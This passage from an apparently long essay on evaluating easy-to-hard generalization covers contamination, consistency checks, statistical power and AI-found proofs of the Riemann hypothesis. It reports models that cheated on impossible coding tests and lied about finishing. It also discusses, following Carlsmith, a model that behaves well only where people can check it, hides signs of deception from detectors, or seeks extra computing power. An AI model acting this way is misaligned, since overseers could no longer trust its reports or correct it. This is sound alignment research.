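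Small amounts of leaked information can greatly reduce a forecast's measured error. Suppose a forecast made without leaked information gives an event a 40% chance, and the event happens. The squared error is 0.36. If partial memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the error falls to 0.09. This reduction is three quarters of what full memorization would bring.

How researchers write the questions can also give away answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes this problem in questions about the past that are written from later news reports. If a company shuts down, journalists write less about it, so the test has fewer questions about its later performance. Web searches limited to earlier dates also leak information about later events. One such search returned an article on the mechanics of the Electoral College that was relevant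 only because of the events of January 6, 2021.

### Solutions that a computer can verify

Some solutions, such as formal proofs, are hard to find but easy for a program to check. Of the checks in this section, only this one can grade answers beyond any person's ability, as it did for the mathematical discoveries of 2026 (covered in the next section).

Checking computer code is less reliable, because somebody has to write the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 programming problems that one of its models, o3, had failed to solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so they rejected working solutions. Every leading model OpenAI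 examined could also reproduce the original fix, or specific wording from the problem, for some tasks.

Hidden tests may also leak. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites an audit in which 23% of Kimi K3.1's attempts included rules from a benchmark's hidden tests that weren't in its instructions.

Success on hard problems that a program can check isn't evidence of easy-to-hard generalization if the model was trained on similar ones. Developers use program-checked problems of every difficulty heavily in reinforcement learning. An experimenter would have to exclude the hard ones from training, which is difficult to confirm for a model someone else trained. Even then, the result would be weak evidence about tasks that no program can check.

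### Consistency between related answers

The remaining check needs no correct answers at all. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, look for questions whose answers must fit together in a known way. If a model's answers *f*(*x*) don't, at least one of them is wrong:

$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots) \implies Q\big(f(x_1), f(x_2), \dots\big)$$

If the questions are related by *P*, their correct answers must be related by *Q*. For example, if two defendants' cases differ only in that one defendant has committed an additional crime, that defendant shouldn't be more likely to get bail. GPT-3.5 sometimes broke this rule.

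They also tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays better than any human and rates positions from −1 (lost) to 1 (won). Playing the engine's own recommended move should barely change its rating. Across 400,000 positions, the rating changed by more than 0.05 in 19.5% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.03%, or about 120 positions. In another test, an automated search found up to nine times as many inconsistencies as random sampling, so a random sample can make a model look more reliable than it is.

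A failed check proves that there is an error but doesn't show which answer is wrong. In the four-stars question, the ratio can't be negative, so this kind of check would have caught the exam's official answer of −√2. Asking for the inverted ratio should also give the reciprocal, about 1.71 instead of 0.59. Passing proves much less, since a model that answered 1 to both versions would pass both checks and be wrong. A human simulator could be just as consistent about a false belief. If a developer trains a model to pass the checks, passing them is no longer independent evidence.

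Running several checks helps less than it seems if they share a weakness. Suppose each of five checks has a 20% chance of missing a serious failure. If the checks fail independently, all five miss it about 0.03% of the time. If they always fail together, for example because the question writers and graders share a misconception, all five miss it 20% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues argue that mistakes of this kind could make an overall safety assessment badly overconfident even when each piece of evidence is sound.

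### How many hard questions a comparison needs

Chance can also produce a misleading result. The usual standards allow a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and require an 80% chance of detecting one that does. If two models have true accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ and answer separate sets of questions, the number each must answer is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

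The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% chance. Distinguishing 60% from 65% requires 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2275)/0.0025, or about 1,470 questions per model.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving both models the same questions and analyzing the difference between their scores on each one, which cancels out some of the variation in question difficulty. If the models' scores correlate at 0.5, about 730 questions are enough.

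Few hard sets are that large. Training on 160 of Hase and colleagues' college questions leaves 443 for testing, enough to detect a difference of about 6.4 points with the same correlation. But on a gain of 8.5 points, about what their examples gave on MMLU, an SGR of 80% differs from one of 100% by only 1.7 points. Detecting that would take roughly 6,700 questions, or 2,700 if the correlation were 0.8. Finding "no significant difference" between easy and hard training on a few hundred questions is therefore weak evidence that easy labels are as good. Larger comparisons have the same problem. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, reanalyzed a public comparison of many models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbors in the ranking weren't statistically significant.

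When hard questions are scarce, collecting several answers to each one makes it possible to detect smaller differences. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten cuts the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. More answers can't remove the uncertainty from having only 198 questions, and rewording the questions adds few independent ones. On one reading test, where many questions share a passage, Miller found that the true standard error was about three times the one calculated by treating every question as independent.

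An experimenter with few hard questions can also choose a task where the hard-trained model scores much higher than the untrained one, which makes SGR less sensitive to chance.

### Checklist for a reported easy-to-hard result

1. Look for the untrained, easy-trained and hard-trained scores on the hard questions, with margins of error. An SGR or an average over all difficulties isn't enough.
2. Count the hard test questions and work out the smallest difference they could detect.
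3. Check whether the questions are newer than the model's training data, or private. If they are neither, treat a high score as possible recall.
4. Ask how well a method would score if it ignored the content, for example by always answering "wrong", picking the most common answer or recognizing who wrote the solution.
5. Find out whether anyone used hard labels to choose the stopping point, layer, settings or random seed.
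6. See who or what marked the hard answers, and how often that marker is wrong.
7. Check that the result holds for more than one measure of difficulty and on a dataset that played no part in developing the method.
8. Compare the distance between the training and test problems with the distance to the problems on which people will use the model.

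## Problems beyond all human ability

Labels for high-school questions may be enough to train a model to answer college questions, but those experiments have an answer key because many people can answer college questions. A developer who relies on easy labels for an unsolved problem assumes that this generalization continues beyond what any person can do. Nobody can test this assumption directly, so the dispute is about whether anything the model relies on changes at that point.

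### Reasons to expect continuity

Whether a claim is true doesn't depend on whether people can work it out. The four-stars question had the same answer in 1850, when nobody could have worked it out. Marks and Tegmark found that one direction in a large model's activations separated true from false statements about both numbers and Spanish words. A direction that general might also work for claims that nobody has settled. Solutions to hard problems also consist largely of simple steps, so a model could get further than any person by making fewer mistakes and trying more approaches.

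AI systems have already surpassed people in some fields. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero plays better than any human, and in 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. But both fields provide a reliable training signal beyond human level. The rules of chess determine who won however strong the players are, and a proof checker works however difficult the theorem is. These systems are therefore weaker evidence that a model can surpass people when its only correct labels come from problems that people can solve.

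### Human answers in the pretraining text

One reason to doubt that current results extend to problems beyond human ability is what Burns and colleagues call "pretraining leakage". Language models learn from text that contains human answers to the kinds of questions that current experiments treat as hard. A base model has already processed college textbooks and worked solutions, so a few high-school examples may only need to prompt it to answer as those texts do. Superhuman knowledge might instead come from patterns in data that no author has described. Burns and colleagues suspect that such knowledge would be more latent, and so harder to elicit.

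Leakage is a wider problem than contamination. An experimenter can avoid contamination by writing new test questions, but a model may still have learned how to solve them from human sources, such as physics textbooks. Hase and colleagues found that SGR declined as training data got easier, but this doesn't resolve the problem either, because humans could answer all their test questions.

Physicists in the 19th century widely believed in a luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves, although *Automated alignment is harder than you think* notes that they had no evidence for it. Suppose a developer in 1880 had trained one model to report what is true and another to answer as a physicist would. Both would have done well on every problem about lenses and orbits that physicists could mark. The models would have disagreed about the aether, and the physicists would have marked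 the truthful one wrong.

A developer could try a version of this today by pretraining a model only on text from before 1905, training it on easy physics problems with reliable labels, and testing it on relativity. But much less text survives from that period, so the model might fail only because it was weak.

### The mathematics of late 2026

AI systems have now solved mathematical problems that no person had solved. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified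 the proof as correct.

| Question | How the communities answered it |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement really the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts had carefully vetted the version in Mathlib |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same proof file |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's version |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's own checker and several independent ones accepted it |

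The checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check in which all 175,187 files compiled. A second checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results on which the main theorems depend.

None of these checks requires anyone to understand the proof. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge released no human-readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but as of November 22 it still relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not fully prove.

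In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model and reported solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of errors, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the reported solutions or progress cover about 9% of them. Readers may find more mistakes, so the three withdrawals don't establish the collection's error rate.

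These results show better-than-human ability on problems where someone can check the answer. The Riemann proof can't be simple recall, because no earlier text contained one. It still relied on human work for much of its material. Torres cites a number theorist who says the argument draws on most of the field's work from the last 50 years.

The results don't isolate the effect of easy labels. Neither company has published how it trained its model, and developers routinely train on problems of every difficulty, using programs to check the answers. Nobody has reported a comparison with the same model trained only on easy problems, so an SGR can't be calculated.

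Checking also makes an unreliable model useful. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, 500 attempts have a 99% chance of including a correct solution, and a checker will find it. Without a checker, about five of those attempts would be right, but the developer couldn't tell which. Easy-to-hard training has to work without a checker. The Riemann proof also took months of expert guidance, while most of OpenAI's results came from a single prompt.

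The verdict alone would have been poor evidence of truthfulness. Most mathematicians already expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true, so a human simulator would also have answered "true". The proof distinguishes a model that knows the answer from one that only repeats what experts believe.

In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike says current alignment work is "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Models are now superhuman in mathematics, but mathematics is also the field where superhuman work is easiest to supervise.

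### Tasks with and without clear criteria

A proof checker needs a precise statement to check. Experts agree on a short, precise statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody has a formal statement of "this AI system is honest" or "this policy is wise". Bowkis and colleagues place tasks on a spectrum from "crisp" to "fuzzy", and separate the fuzzy tasks that people judge well from those they judge badly.

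| Kind of task | Example | Can people supply reliable labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear criteria | Proving a theorem | Yes, often with a program's help |
| No exact criteria, easy to judge | Spotting a bus in a picture, writing | Yes |
| No exact criteria, hard to judge | Deciding what a safety experiment implies about a future model | No, their judgment is systematically flawed |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects training on more and more checkable tasks to carry over to tasks that can't be checked. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Amodei compares this with the history of pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of mostly literary text and generalized poorly. GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the internet and could do things it had never seen, such as continuing a list of house sizes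 and prices by fitting a rough line to them. Amodei argues that reinforcement learning is following the same path, from mathematics contests to code to many other tasks, and that the training tasks are meant to produce generalization, not to cover every skill.

Amodei also claims that "substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't" is already visible. Amodei's remaining doubt is about tasks such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. If the prediction fails, Amodei expects models to master the checkable tasks but only some of the others.

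Bowkis and colleagues reply that training on human judgments already explains why models write well, and that such training should fail on tasks people judge badly. They also cite signs that behavior gets worse as tasks get harder. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples.

The quality of current models' writing can't settle this, because developers train them on both checkable tasks and human feedback. A better experiment would be to train one copy of a model only on checkable tasks, then have people compare its writing with that of a copy without this training. If the trained copy wrote clearly better, that would support Amodei's view, though only for tasks that people can judge. The cheating figures don't settle it either, since a model could learn to cheat on tests and still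 give honest advice.

In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that skills learned on checkable tasks often work elsewhere, but less well. He adds that more tasks are at least partly checkable than people might think. For example, a program can check the orbits and fuel budget of a Mars mission, though deciding whether the whole plan is sensible would still take judgment.

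Experiments can also make up for weak judgment. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that people have a good record of evaluating experimental science, because further experiments expose mistakes. Their record is much weaker in philosophy and futurism, where people test ideas mainly by thinking and arguing about them. Carlsmith suggests automating experimental safety research first, then using it to improve methods of evaluating other safety research. Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful about learning from mistakes, because a developer might release a dangerous system before anyone discovers that the safety assessment was wrong.

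### When a model can tell which problems nobody can check

A model might recognize unlabeled problems by their difficulty and behave differently on them. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that probes on a model's activations could predict how hard people find a problem.

Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) analyzes a closely related case, the step from situations that are safe to test to situations in which an AI system could do catastrophic harm. The same reasoning applies to the step from labeled to unlabeled problems. Developers normally train a system on one set of problems, A, see that it also works on another, B, and infer that it will work on C, which they can't test. If the system knows which set it is facing and wants the chance to misbehave on C, its good behavior on A and B is much weaker evidence that it will behave well on C.

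Suppose a developer considers three kinds of model possible and runs five independent tests, each on an unfamiliar kind of problem that people can grade. A brittle model has a 50% chance of passing each test.

| Kind of model | Probability before | Chance of passing all five | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves well everywhere | 80% | 100% | 88.6% |
| Brittle on unfamiliar problems | 10% | 3% | 0.3% |
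| Behaves well only where people can check | 10% | 100% | 11.1% |

The tests nearly rule out the brittle model but make the deceptive one slightly more likely, and many more tests of the same kind wouldn't change that.

Carlsmith therefore proposes dealing with deception separately, in a plan with four steps:

1. Get the system to follow instructions wherever testing is safe, and evaluate accurately whether it does.
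2. Make sure it isn't faking good behavior there.
3. Study how its behavior generalizes between testable situations until predictions about the untestable ones are reliable.
4. Give it instructions that rule out harmful behavior.

For the third step, Carlsmith describes a system that could press a button for extra computing power, which would help with almost any task. Developers train it not to press the button, but during training it never meets fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. To predict how it will behave with them, the developers can also hold out fans of several other teams from training and test whether the system presses the button with any of them. If the system isn't trying to mislead anyone, success in these tests is good evidence that it won't press the button with Dolphins fans. The equivalent for easy-to-hard training is to hold out whole subjects and difficulty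 levels that experts can mark.

Carlsmith considers the second step the hardest. Developers could give a model a fake opportunity to misbehave, though a capable model might recognize it as fake. They could also deliberately train a model to deceive and then study it, or look for signs of deception in a model's internal states. If they train a model against a detector for these signs, it may learn to hide them. Carlsmith considers it safer to use the detector only to compare training methods, although repeated comparisons can also favor models that hide deception well.

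Even a system that isn't deceiving anyone could fail on problems beyond human ability, because the held-out groups may all be too different from those problems. Carlsmith expects the greatest uncertainty when a system gains abilities and moves to untested situations at the same time, and recommends that it gain new abilities on problems where people can test it before it works where they can't. Developers could also advance one generation at a time, with each trusted system helping to check a slightly more capable successor. Lee and colleagues' self-labeling arithmetic models worked in a similar way, and uncaught errors carried over into later rounds. The researchers could measure those errors because they knew the right answers.
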